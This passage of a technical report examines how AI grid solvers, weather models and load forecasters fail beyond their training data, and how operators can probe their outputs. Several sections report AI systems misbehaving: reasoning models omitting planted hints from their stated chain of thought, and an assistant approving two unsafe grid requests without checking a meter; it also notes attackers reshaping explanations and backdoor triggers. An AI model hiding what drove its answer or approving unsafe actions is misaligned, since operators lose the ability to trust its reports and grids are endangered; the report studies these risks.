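With 12 lengthened lines and single outages, m can be at most 12/11, or about 1.09, so single outages cover an increase of up to 9% in the length of all 12 lines. This bound leaves out the direct changes to line properties in GENCO's training data, which were as large as 20%. But the lengths in the test started at double the normal value, well beyond both ranges.

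### Heavier load

As load rises, voltage falls slowly at first and then steeply. Beyond some maximum load, the power-flow equations have no solution, and a grid pushed to that point can suffer a voltage collapse. A two-bus example shows why training at normal loads prepares a model poorly for these conditions.

Suppose a source with voltage 1 supplies a load P through a line with reactance X, and the load draws no reactive power. If δ is the angle between the two buses and v is the voltage at the load, the balance equations reduce to

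P = v sin δ / X and cos δ = v

Eliminating δ gives (PX)² = v²(1 − v²), and the normal operating voltage is the higher of the two solutions:

v² = (1 + √(1 − 4P²X²)) / 2

With X = 0.5, the maximum load is 1.0. The table compares the true voltage with a straight line through the first two points.

| Load | True voltage | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| 0.9 | 0.847 | 0.914 |
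| 1.0 | 0.707 | 0.901 |
| 1.1 | No solution | 0.888 |

If the lowest safe voltage is 0.90, the grid falls below it at a load of about 0.78, while the straight line predicts that the grid is still just within its limits at a load of 1.0. A neural network can fit a curve, but data from loads of 0.4 to 0.5 contain very little information about the steep part.

Fine-tuned GENCO made much the same mistake on the 118-bus grid. Its predicted voltage followed the true voltage within its training range but fell far too slowly beyond it. At the maximum load, its voltage errors and power imbalances were 100 to 1,000 times as large as at normal load.

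On the 2,000-bus grid, LUMINA's error started out 2.5 times smaller than that of the DC approximation but reached 16 times the DC error at the maximum load. At 90% of the maximum load and above, a conventional solver could not complete a power flow from any of LUMINA's answers.

GridSFM did much better. Its errors in generator output and its reactive-power violations stayed below those of the DC approximation up to the maximum. The violations only doubled, to 15% of the generators' range, and its settings produced a valid power flow at every load up to the limit.

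The training ranges probably explain much of this difference. The 2,000-bus grid could carry at most 1.31 times its base load. GridSFM's training data went up to 1.20 times the base load, or 92% of that maximum, while LUMINA's stopped at 1.01 times, or 77%. GENCO had to extrapolate further, because its training data stopped at about 1.25 times the base load and the 118-bus grid could carry between 2.45 and 3.43 times. GridSFM's result is still useful to an operator, and it suggests that developers can improve a model's behaviour under stress by training it on loads closer to the grid's maximum.

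A model can predict stressed conditions accurately even when they are rare in its training data. In one of Puech and colleagues' datasets, only 0.0071% of the lines were overloaded, but GENCO predicted the loading of slightly overloaded lines with an average error of 0.4% of their rating. Those overloads came from the same range of loads and outages as the rest of the data, so the model didn't have to extrapolate.

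### Unseen grids

For the last test, Jolotia and Pareek ran the pretrained models on public test grids that were not in their training sets. They drew 500 samples for each grid and kept those that a conventional solver could solve, which left 302 to 500 per grid. They also rated how similar each grid was to a model's training grids on five properties, including the number of buses and the ratio of resistance to reactance.

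A grid's similarity to the training grids was a poor predictor of a model's accuracy. On a grid within its training range on all five properties, LUMINA's error was 17 times that of the DC approximation, and only 22% of its answers led to a valid power flow. GridSFM was about as accurate on a new grid slightly outside its training range as on its training grid, but its error rose to ten times that of the DC approximation on the most different grid. GENCO was worse than the DC approximation on every grid, even one that provided some of its training data.

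The DC equations help explain why two grids with the same size and similar averages can respond very differently to the same loads. The angles are θ = W⁻¹p, and every entry of the inverse matrix W⁻¹ can depend on every line in the grid.

The developers' own results support this. Puech and colleagues measured an average imbalance of 11.07 MW for GENCO on an unseen 118-bus grid, compared with 2.30 MW for the DC approximation. Bhan and colleagues used GridSFM's answers as starting points for an exact solver on an unseen 10,000-bus grid, and the solver failed in all 100 cases.

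### Silent failure

A conventional solver that cannot find an answer reports that it has not converged. These models return an answer of the usual form even when it is wrong, with no sign of the error, which is called silent failure. In the two-bus example, the straight line gives a plausible voltage of 0.888 at a load of 1.1, where no solution exists. GridSFM likewise returned settings at loads 10% above the maximum the 2,000-bus grid could carry.

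An operator can detect some errors without knowing the true answer by putting the model's voltages into the balance equations and calculating the imbalance, but this check can miss others. When Jolotia and Pareek lengthened the lines on the 118-bus grid, the imbalance in LUMINA's answers stayed at 136 MW while the error in its generator schedule grew. An operator who had accepted 136 MW as normal for this model would have had no warning of the growing error.

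A model's built-in warning can also fail. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) tested GridSFM-Open 1.1.0, which includes an output meant to indicate whether a case has a valid solution. The tests used 500 scenarios for each of two synthetic grids, modelled on Texas and South Carolina. At the standard threshold, the pretrained model flagged none of the Texas scenarios and all 500 of the South Carolina ones. Conventional solvers failed on two Texas scenarios and 12 South Carolina ones. Separate detectors of unfamiliar inputs might do better.

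Always returning an answer can be an advantage. Puech and colleagues also tested GENCO on state estimation, where the standard method sometimes fails because there are too few good readings. In those cases GENCO's error was only about 10% higher than usual, and a slightly worse estimate is better than none. But when the load is more than the grid can carry, the operator needs to know that no solution exists.

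### Training on the physics and on more varied grids

Some of these weaknesses come from how developers train the models. Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues tested four changes to training in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026). They trained three smaller power-flow models (CANOS-PF, PowerFlowNet and GraphConv) on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses, then ran them on an unseen 500-bus grid.

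The first change was a physics-based loss. Instead of penalising the difference between the model's answer and a solver's, it penalises the average power imbalance at the n buses:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |ΔSᵢ|

Here ΔSᵢ combines the active and reactive imbalance at bus i. The developer needs no solved cases, because the equations are enough to score an answer. This method substantially improved PowerFlowNet and GraphConv on the unseen grid but not CANOS-PF, whose original loss already penalised imbalances.

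Training on all three small grids together worked about as well as training on only the 118-bus grid, the best of the three. Adding random outages helped GraphConv but sometimes made the other two models worse, possibly because some of the resulting grids had no valid solution.

Varying the lines' electrical properties during training worked better. Sanghi and colleagues multiplied each line's properties by a random factor, which reduced CANOS-PF's average imbalance on the unseen grid by 54.6% when it was trained on the 118-bus grid and by 41.6% when it was trained on all three. PowerFlowNet also improved, but GraphConv didn't improve significantly because it takes no line properties as input. For the same reason, this method would probably not help the version of LUMINA that ignored longer lines.

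Even the 54.6% improvement leaves nearly half of the error, and training on smaller grids did not fully replace training on the target grid. Sanghi and colleagues did not try adding lines during training, which would be the most direct way to address the failures that Jolotia and Pareek found.

Physics-based training also solves less of the problem in optimal power flow. An ordinary power-flow answer that balances at every bus is normally the right one, but in optimal power flow many schedules satisfy the physics and only the cheapest is correct. Jin and colleagues trained one design on 30-bus and 118-bus grids and tested it on a 57-bus grid. Adding penalties for physical violations cut its violation score from 1.48 to 0.018, the same score as a model trained on the 57-bus grid. But its prediction error fell only from 5.6 to 5.2, compared with 0.009 for the model trained on that grid.

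### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning on the target grid is the most effective remedy so far. With 1,000 solved cases from the new 118-bus grid, GENCO's average imbalance fell from 11.07 MW to 1.93 MW, slightly better than the DC approximation. With 10,000 cases it fell to 0.27 MW, compared with 0.92 MW for a model trained from scratch on the same cases. At 250,000 cases, training from scratch gave better results, so pretraining mainly reduces the amount of data a utility needs.

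Synthetic cases take little compute to produce. Puech and colleagues' software generated about 200,000 solved power flows for a 118-bus grid in 6.4 processor-hours. Real data are scarcer. To adapt GENCO to Hydro-Québec's grid, the researchers first trained it on synthetic cases for that grid and then on 15,000 real ones, most of a year of half-hourly records. Its average imbalance was 3.36 MW, compared with 21.1 MW for a model trained from scratch on the same real cases and 2.90 MW for the DC approximation. GENCO's imbalance was falling as they added data.

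Bhan and colleagues adapted GridSFM to the 10,000-bus grid with only 100 solved cases and less than 80 minutes on one graphics processor. The exact solver then succeeded from the adapted model's starting points in all 100 test cases. Solving one case conventionally takes roughly two minutes on that grid, so preparing the 100 cases one after another and fine-tuning would take about four and a half hours, as long as solving 140 cases conventionally. That is a small fraction of the solving time for a planning study with thousands of cases, but an operator who has just lost several lines can't wait that long for a model of the new grid.

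Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's cost error faster than it reduces violations of the grid's physical constraints. In Kemabonta and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 100 solved cases cut the median cost error on the Texas grid from 5.36% to 0.44%, but 24.1% of the answers still overloaded at least one line, and the largest imbalance at any bus was typically 89 MW. With 1,000 cases, the share of answers with overloads fell to 17.9% on the Texas grid, but every answer for the South Carolina grid still overloaded at least one line. A utility that judged the fine-tuned model by cost error alone would accept schedules that its grid could not carry out.

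## Rare weather, new demand and unfamiliar emergencies

A low average error can also hide serious failures in weather and demand forecasts. Suppose a demand forecaster is normally wrong by 100 MW, but by 1,000 MW during the 20 hours of a severe cold snap. Its mean error over the 8,760 hours of the year is

(8,740 × 100 + 20 × 1,000) / 8,760 ≈ 102 MW

This is only about 2% more than in a year without the cold snap. A competing forecast that was off by 103 MW every hour would have a worse annual score, even though its error during the cold snap would be about a tenth as large. At the $1,000 per megawatt-hour that Santee Cooper can pay on its coldest day, a shortfall of 1,000 MW for 20 hours would cost $20 million. The root-mean-square error would rise by about 11%, because it gives more weight to large errors. But if the test year had no cold snap, neither measure would show the problem.

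### New conditions and changed relationships

In a record heat wave, the temperature is new to the model, but people still respond to heat by turning on their air conditioning. When thousands of households install solar panels, the temperature may be ordinary, but demand from the grid at that temperature is lower than it used to be. The heat wave changes P(x), the distribution of the inputs x, while the panels change P(y | x), the distribution of demand y for given inputs.

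Data from hotter places, or from simulated heat waves, can help with the first problem, but more history can make the second one worse. Suppose noon demand on a 30 °C day was 2,500 MW for nine years, and new solar panels cut it to 1,900 MW in the tenth. A forecasting model that uses only temperature and weights all ten years equally will predict the average, 2,440 MW, which is now 540 MW too high. The utility needs to give recent data more weight or add the panels' output as an input.

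The grid-solver tests mostly involved new inputs, but longer lines changed the relationship for the tested version of LUMINA, which received no line properties.

### Storms stronger than any in training

A clear way to test whether a model can forecast unprecedented weather is to train it without the strongest storms and then test it on them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, using weather data from 1979 to 2015. They removed every sample in which pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This took out a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 or above. A control set of the same size kept the strong storms. They trained five versions of the model on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

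The versions trained with strong storms forecast the storms' growth fairly well. Those trained without them forecast pressures barely below 980 hPa, whereas the real storms fell below 970 hPa. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, these versions predicted that it would weaken. Yet they were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so ordinary scores would not have revealed the problem. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the forecast indicated the error.

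Strong storms in another ocean did help. The researchers trained more versions of the model, each without strong storms from one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These correctly forecast that every test storm in the missing basin would intensify, though they were generally less accurate than versions trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, probably because they form by a different mechanism. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), the team reached a similar conclusion about Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024: a model can forecast an event that is new to one region if similar events have happened in another.

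### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI models, including versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The study counted a record whenever the weather at a grid point went beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for that calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

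Most of the AI models were more accurate than the physics-based model HRES across all the weather in 2020, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit at each location. The AI models also tended to miss the same records, so switching from one to another would offer limited protection.

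Part of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. Each of these AI models gives a single forecast. GraphCast's developers trained it to minimise squared error, which is lowest when the model predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of 42 °C and an 80% chance of 37 °C, the average is 38 °C, so even a perfect model of this kind would not forecast 42 °C. Absolute error, also common in training, is lowest at the median, which here is 37 °C. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 42 °C.

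*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of possible forecasts, using heat records over land in 2022. In forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2, the model that Santee Cooper is adopting, scored 24% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at predicting whether a record would be broken. In 39% to 45% of records, the temperature was higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble then predicted too many records.

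These results depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. The researchers mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, which was also used to fine-tune the AI models. When they used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble was better at predicting records at some lead times. Against 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 was again ahead, by 10% to 19%, but about half of the station records were higher than every forecast in its ensemble.

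Wessel and colleagues' results are the better guide to current models for a utility that plans with probabilities. A utility that feeds a single temperature forecast into its demand model may still miss the peak. Their study covers only heat in one year, so it is not evidence against the findings on cold and wind. The cyclone experiment isolates extrapolation better than either study, because a record temperature for London may be ordinary in a hotter city that is also in the model's training data.

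Current models forecast a cyclone's path better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of them, FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But for the first several days, both FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds.

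A correction can fix much of this. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) added a fairly simple one to ECMWF's AIFS and matched the best operational forecasts of wind and pressure up to seven days ahead, including for storms that strengthened rapidly. That doesn't show that the correction would work for a storm stronger than any on record. Google DeepMind's model predicted when Hurricane Isaias would hit Florida in October 2026 to within a few hours, three days ahead, while the physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least a day too late, according to preliminary figures in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). But Isaias was a Category 2 storm, well within past experience, so that success doesn't show how well such models would forecast a record storm either.

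### Demand forecasts against local models and simple rules

Pretrained forecasters have an advantage just after demand changes, because they need little local history. *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (Simeone, 2026) tested several on Texas demand in three periods, including spring 2020, when lockdowns cut demand by 15% to 20%. With one week of history, the error of Amazon's Chronos-Bolt was less than a sixth of that of SARIMA, a standard statistical model fitted to the same week. With 12 weeks, SARIMA's error was only about 17% higher than Chronos-Bolt's. These averages combine the lockdown with two periods of more ordinary demand, so they don't show how much of the advantage came from handling the change.

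Large errors in the weather inputs can cancel out that advantage. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) compared a fine-tuned Chronos-2, a newer Amazon model, with TimesNet, the best of four models trained only on local data. The models forecast demand a day ahead, using forecasts of temperature and other conditions. The researchers added random errors, scaled to the typical error of a simple statistical forecast, to most of these inputs. The table gives the average error of the demand forecasts in MW.

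| Forecast inputs | New England, Chronos-2 | New England, TimesNet | California, Chronos-2 | California, TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 567 | 567 | 698 |
| Perfect | 230 | 264 | 479 | 549 |
| Typical errors | 337 | 301 | 590 | 572 |
| Five times typical | 986 | 707 | 866 | 846 |

TimesNet handled bad inputs better, but with the largest errors both models did worse than they had with no forecast inputs. A utility that noticed errors this large in its weather forecast would have done better to drop the forecast. The added errors were independent from hour to hour, so the test doesn't cover real heat waves, when forecast temperatures can be too low for days.

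Without fine-tuning, Chronos-2 also beat all the local models when none of them had forecast inputs. TimesFM 2.5, the forecaster NextEra is deploying, was less accurate than TimesNet on two of the three datasets, but it used only past demand, while TimesNet also used past weather.

A forecasting model's reported gain depends on what it is compared with. In *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, ChandraMohan (2026) compared week-ahead demand forecasts with two simple rules. One repeated last week's demand, and the other used whichever of several daily and weekly patterns had worked best on earlier data. Chronos-Bolt's median gain was 17.3% over the first rule and 11.9% over the second. It clearly beat the first rule in 21 of 30 cases and the second in 14. ChandraMohan also trained two local models, but they usually did worse than the simple rules, so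 outperforming them is only weak evidence of a good forecast.

Models that forecast well for whole regions may do worse for smaller areas. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports average zero-shot errors from 7.7% to more than 14% for individual solar and wind sites and demand zones, and describes them as far too high for grid operations. Chronos-2's zero-shot error for California as a whole was 2.7% in another study, though the two studies scaled their errors differently.

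### Data centres, solar panels and tariffs

AI data centres can change the relationship between past and future demand within minutes. *Deployment-Efficient Short-Term Load Forecasting in AI Data Centers via Sequence-to-Point Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains that switching between computing jobs can cause abrupt jumps in power use, and that grid operators often can't see these jobs. *Regime-Adaptive Weighted Ensemble Learning for Computing-Driven Dynamic Load Forecasting* (2026) reports minute-scale errors below 1% for a method designed for such loads. It is harder to say how well pretrained forecasters would do, partly because there is little public data. *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes one dataset as the only known public one that shows how AI workloads affect a data centre's power use.

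A model can handle some of these changes if it receives the missing input. *Chronos-2* (2026) gives the example of a shop that closes on certain days. Past sales alone don't reveal when the next closure will be, but the model can adjust its forecast if it also receives the opening schedule. For a data centre, the equivalent would be a schedule of large computing jobs, which the owner may not want to share.

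Simulated data are only a partial substitute for local records. *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (2026) gave Chronos-2 simulated histories for new solar sites. On two datasets, Chronos-2's forecasts drifted towards the simulator's seasonal average and were too high, because the simulation left out shading, dirt and ageing panels. A new electricity tariff could cause a similar problem by moving car charging to midnight without any change in the weather, but no public test of pretrained forecasters seems to isolate the effect of a tariff.

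### Test data that leaked into pretraining

A forecasting model may do well on a test because its pretraining data included the test series (direct leakage) or a closely related one, such as rainfall from a nearby gauge on the same days (indirect leakage). In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured how much direct leakage might have helped four Chronos models by comparing rain gauges they found in the released training files with similar gauges not listed there.

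The models were slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on. After adjusting for how hard each group was to forecast, the researchers estimated that any hidden benefit from that training was at most 5.2%, or 5.7% if they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. These percentages refer to the score used to train Chronos, so they can't be converted into megawatts. The benefit may be small because Chronos probably saw each day of these records only about once. When the researchers planted copies in the training data of six models, five showed a detectable benefit after 8 to 80 exposures, and the sixth showed none after 320.

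Demand could be different because it is more regular than rain. Indirect leakage may also matter more than these figures suggest. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training a small model on related series from the same period changed its error by about 12% on average.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) recommends testing only on data recorded after all the training data. This rules out leakage, but the newer period may be easier or harder to forecast. In Yang and colleagues' data, rainfall after June 2024 was easier to forecast than earlier rainfall, and the gap was about twice the difference between their two groups of gauges. A utility can largely avoid direct leakage by testing on its own private meter readings, but it should be more careful with well-known events. A model released in 2025 may have trained on public records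 of the 2021 Texas winter storm, so a good forecast of that storm would be weak evidence that the model can forecast the next one.

### Language models in unfamiliar emergencies

An assistant can fail in an emergency because it lacks information or because it makes a poor decision with the information it has. Suppose an outage cuts off a district that was drawing 20 MW from the grid and another 10 MW from its rooftop panels. Many panels wait several minutes after power returns before restarting, so the district will at first draw about 30 MW from the grid. An assistant that lacks information about this delay will plan for 20 MW. If it accounts for the delay but still recommends reconnecting the whole district to a line with 25 MW to spare, it has made a poor decision.

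No published tests appear to separate these failures in unfamiliar emergencies. The simulated nuclear control room described earlier tested deliberate attacks. But tests on routine grid analysis suggest that a model can understand a request and still handle it wrongly. In Shamseldein's *Grid-Mind* (2026), an agent that assessed requests to connect to the grid interpreted all 50 test requests correctly but chose the right simulation tool for only 84% of them. In *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the best model achieved a joint accuracy of 74.2% on power-system tasks. Models differed in how well they found evidence, reasoned about it and used tools.

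Further training can supply some of the missing knowledge. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model trained to imitate an optimiser's decisions about which lines to open. Ordinary grid software can then check each plan the model produces. This training may not prepare the model for an emergency unlike its examples, but the check doesn't depend on the model having seen a similar case.

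A utility could tell the two kinds of failure apart by running each simulated emergency twice, adding the relevant facts to the prompt the second time. If the assistant then responds correctly, better documents or retrieval may be enough. If it still recommends reconnecting the whole district, more documents won't help, and the utility would need to simulate the recommended action before anyone carries it out.

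## What operators can learn about why a model gave an answer

Suppose a forecasting model predicts 300 MW more demand than usual, or an assistant recommends reconnecting a district after an outage. The engineer on duty may want to know what drove that output. The team that chose the model may want to know what it computes in general, for instance whether a weather model has learned anything like the concept of a storm. The utility needs to know whether explanations help its staff act correctly in time. Researchers use different methods for each question, and an accurate answer to one may not help with the others.

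### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Input attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one output. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The idea is to reveal the inputs one at a time and record how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders:

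φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over all n! orders in which the inputs can be revealed, and S is the set revealed before input i. The term v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

Most models need all their inputs, so someone has to decide what v(S) means when some are missing. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two common choices. The interventional version fills the gaps with values from past data regardless of the known inputs, while the observational version uses only values consistent with them.

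The choice can determine which sensor the model's output is attributed to. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity and have always agreed, with an average reading of 0. Both now read 2. The model's output is the first sensor's reading (f = x₁), so it ignores the second sensor.

| Known readings | Interventional output | Observational output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 only | 2 | 2 |
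| Sensor 2 only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the interventional version, revealing sensor 1 adds 2 in either order and revealing sensor 2 adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (2, 0). In the observational version, either reading is enough to infer the other, so whichever is revealed first gets all the credit. Each sensor is first in half of the orders, which gives (1, 1). If both readings are wrong, a technician who sees (1, 1) might start by repairing sensor 2, which would not change the forecast.

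In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a similar example to argue that the interventional version is correct. Chen and colleagues think the right version depends on the purpose. In a simulation with real loan data, they changed applicants' details in the order that each version ranked them. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster, because it credited only details the model used. But when they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, they identified more of those 40 with the observational ranking. An engineer tracing a bad forecast to a faulty input has a problem more like the loan applicant's.

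The observational version can even credit an input that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths, but the observational explanation still gave it some credit because it was correlated with the model's inputs. Similarly, if line length were correlated with the inputs to the version of LUMINA that received no line properties, an observational explanation might credit line length and so hide the flaw.

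The interventional version may run the model on combinations of inputs that have never occurred, such as one sensor reading 0 while its duplicate reads 2. That is harmless for f = x₁, but a neural network's output for such an input may mean very little. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes this objection and adds that the observational version requires a further model of how the inputs are related.

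Other attribution methods make different assumptions, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper also cites evidence that an attacker can change an explanation almost arbitrarily while barely changing the prediction. So a sensible-looking explanation is not good evidence that the readings behind it are genuine.

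### Explaining a grid operator's load forecast

In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for day-ahead forecasts of demand on the grid of TransnetBW, a German transmission operator. An exact calculation requires 2ⁿ forecasts for n inputs, one for each combination of known and missing inputs. They therefore sorted the inputs into seven groups (four periods of past demand, temperature, sunshine and holidays), which reduced the number of combinations to 128. The two pretrained forecasters they used, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, accept incomplete inputs, so they could withhold a group instead of substituting other values for it. An explanation took about five seconds for Chronos-2 and six minutes for TabPFN-TS.

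Past demand accounted for 89% of the attribution for Chronos-2's forecasts, and the weather and holiday inputs accounted for the other 11%. Yet adding those inputs cut the average error from 214 MW to 156 MW (27%). They matter a great deal on a few days, such as holidays or days when the temperature changes sharply, and an average over the year doesn't show how much they matter on those days.

Explanations of forecasts for single days are more useful. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas period, Chronos-2's demand forecast was too low. The holiday input had raised the forecast, but low demand on the previous day, a public holiday, had lowered it. An operator who saw that explanation in advance could have recognised that the previous day was a poor guide and raised the forecast.

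The two models also relied on different inputs for ordinary Sundays, even though those inputs carried the same information. TabPFN-TS used the holiday input, which also marks Sundays, to predict lower demand, while Chronos-2 mostly inferred the weekly pattern from past demand.

The method is fast because it groups the last 24 hourly readings into one input, but this means it can't show which readings an attacker changed. Treating each hour separately would give 30 inputs and about a billion combinations, which would take more than a year to test at the same speed. Sampling some of the combinations is faster but less exact.

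Hertel and colleagues checked the explanations against what experts know about demand and found that they matched. For example, forecasts rose when cold days got colder and when clouds reduced the output of rooftop solar panels. This check would catch a model that had learned something absurd, but not a backdoor unless the data happened to contain the trigger.

In some grid models, the attention weights provide an explanation that takes less computation. These weights determine how much the network draws on each neighbouring bus. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) uses them to rank the lines in a grid by importance, but cautions that the weights alone do not show what caused an output.

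### Whether a language model's stated reasoning is the real reason

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads to the answer. This text may not show what actually produced the answer. Researchers test whether it does by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers for which it does.

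*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models still mentioned hints significantly more often than other language models did. Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hints at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

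Suppose a false note in a work order changes 20 of an assistant's recommendations. At the lowest acknowledgement rate Young reports, the assistant's reasoning would omit the note in about 12 of them, and at the highest rate in about two. When a hint that the user preferred a certain answer changed a model's answer, the reasoning omitted the hint 46% of the time. That is worrying for a control room, where an engineer may ask an assistant to confirm a plan.

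Staff who see only the final answer would learn even less. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are also usually shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The tests also used exam questions with planted hints, and the models are no longer the newest. A utility would need to repeat the test with its own assistant and types of documents. Even a high score would show only that the reasoning usually mentions a planted hint, not that the rest is accurate.

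A log of what the assistant did is more reliable evidence than the reasoning it gives. In Xia's grid test, the tool-call log showed that Claude Haiku had approved two unsafe requests without reading an independent meter. A supervisor could act on that fact without trusting the model's reasoning.

### Looking inside weather models

Attribution treats the model as a box with inputs and outputs. To find out what it computes in general, researchers examine the numbers inside it. GraphCast represents the atmosphere at 40,962 points around the globe, with 512 numbers at each. No single number has an obvious meaning, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite them as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

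h ≈ b + Σ zₖdₖ

Here h is the list of 512 numbers at one point, b is a constant, and each dₖ is a pattern called a feature. The activation zₖ measures how strongly feature k is present. In the main GraphCast studies, the autoencoder has 4,096 features but can use only 32 at each point, which makes each feature more likely to correspond to something recognisable.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, found features in GraphCast that tracked tropical cyclones, the seasons and the extent of sea ice. GraphCast receives no data on sea ice extent, so it must infer it from other variables. Researchers could use the sea ice feature to check whether sea ice explains the colder forecasts that GraphCast made from ECMWF's new analysis, but nobody appears to have tried this.

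A feature that tracks cyclones might play no part in forecasting them, so MacMillan and Ouellette also varied its activation during a forecast of Hurricane Ida. The storm strengthened when they increased the activation and weakened when they reduced it, while its track stayed roughly the same. Wind and pressure mostly remained in physical balance, but at the largest increase, 50%, the storm grew uncontrollably and unphysically.

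In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) ran a stricter test on seven storms that had intensified rapidly. When they reduced features associated with convection to the strength they normally have on storm-free days, the forecast fall in the storms' central pressure shrank by a median of 2.5 hPa. Doing the same to features associated with low-level rotation shrank it by a median of 3.0 hPa. Reducing unrelated features that were active about as often changed it by less than 0.1 hPa.

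GraphCast tends to forecast such storms as too weak, so Gu and Last tried to correct this by amplifying the same features. Amplifying the convection feature cut the pressure error by a median of 51% when they used the setting that worked best for each storm in hindsight. But a forecaster would have to choose the setting before knowing the outcome. When the researchers chose it using only the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.4 hPa. Amplifying the rotation feature instead reduced the median error to 2.5 hPa, but adding the average error from the other storms to the forecast reduced it to 2.3 hPa. These errors are relative to ERA5, whose central pressures for the seven storms are themselves more than 40 hPa too high.

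They found a feature with no physical meaning that is active at the same points of GraphCast's internal grid whatever the weather. Removing it raised the error in two-day forecasts of a standard measure of global circulation by 19%, whereas removing a feature with similar coverage made almost no difference. An auditor who examined only the features that resemble weather would therefore miss one that contributes to the forecast's accuracy.

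Autoencoders trained on the same layer of a model can also find different features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five on one layer of GraphCast and compared their features with 205 real cyclones. The individual features differed each time, and the best match to the cyclones' positions varied from 0.35 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The broader pattern recurred, however. Several features related to each property of a storm, and some related to both position and pressure. A weather service therefore can't assume that every audit will find the same "cyclone feature".

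### Looking inside load forecasters and grid solvers

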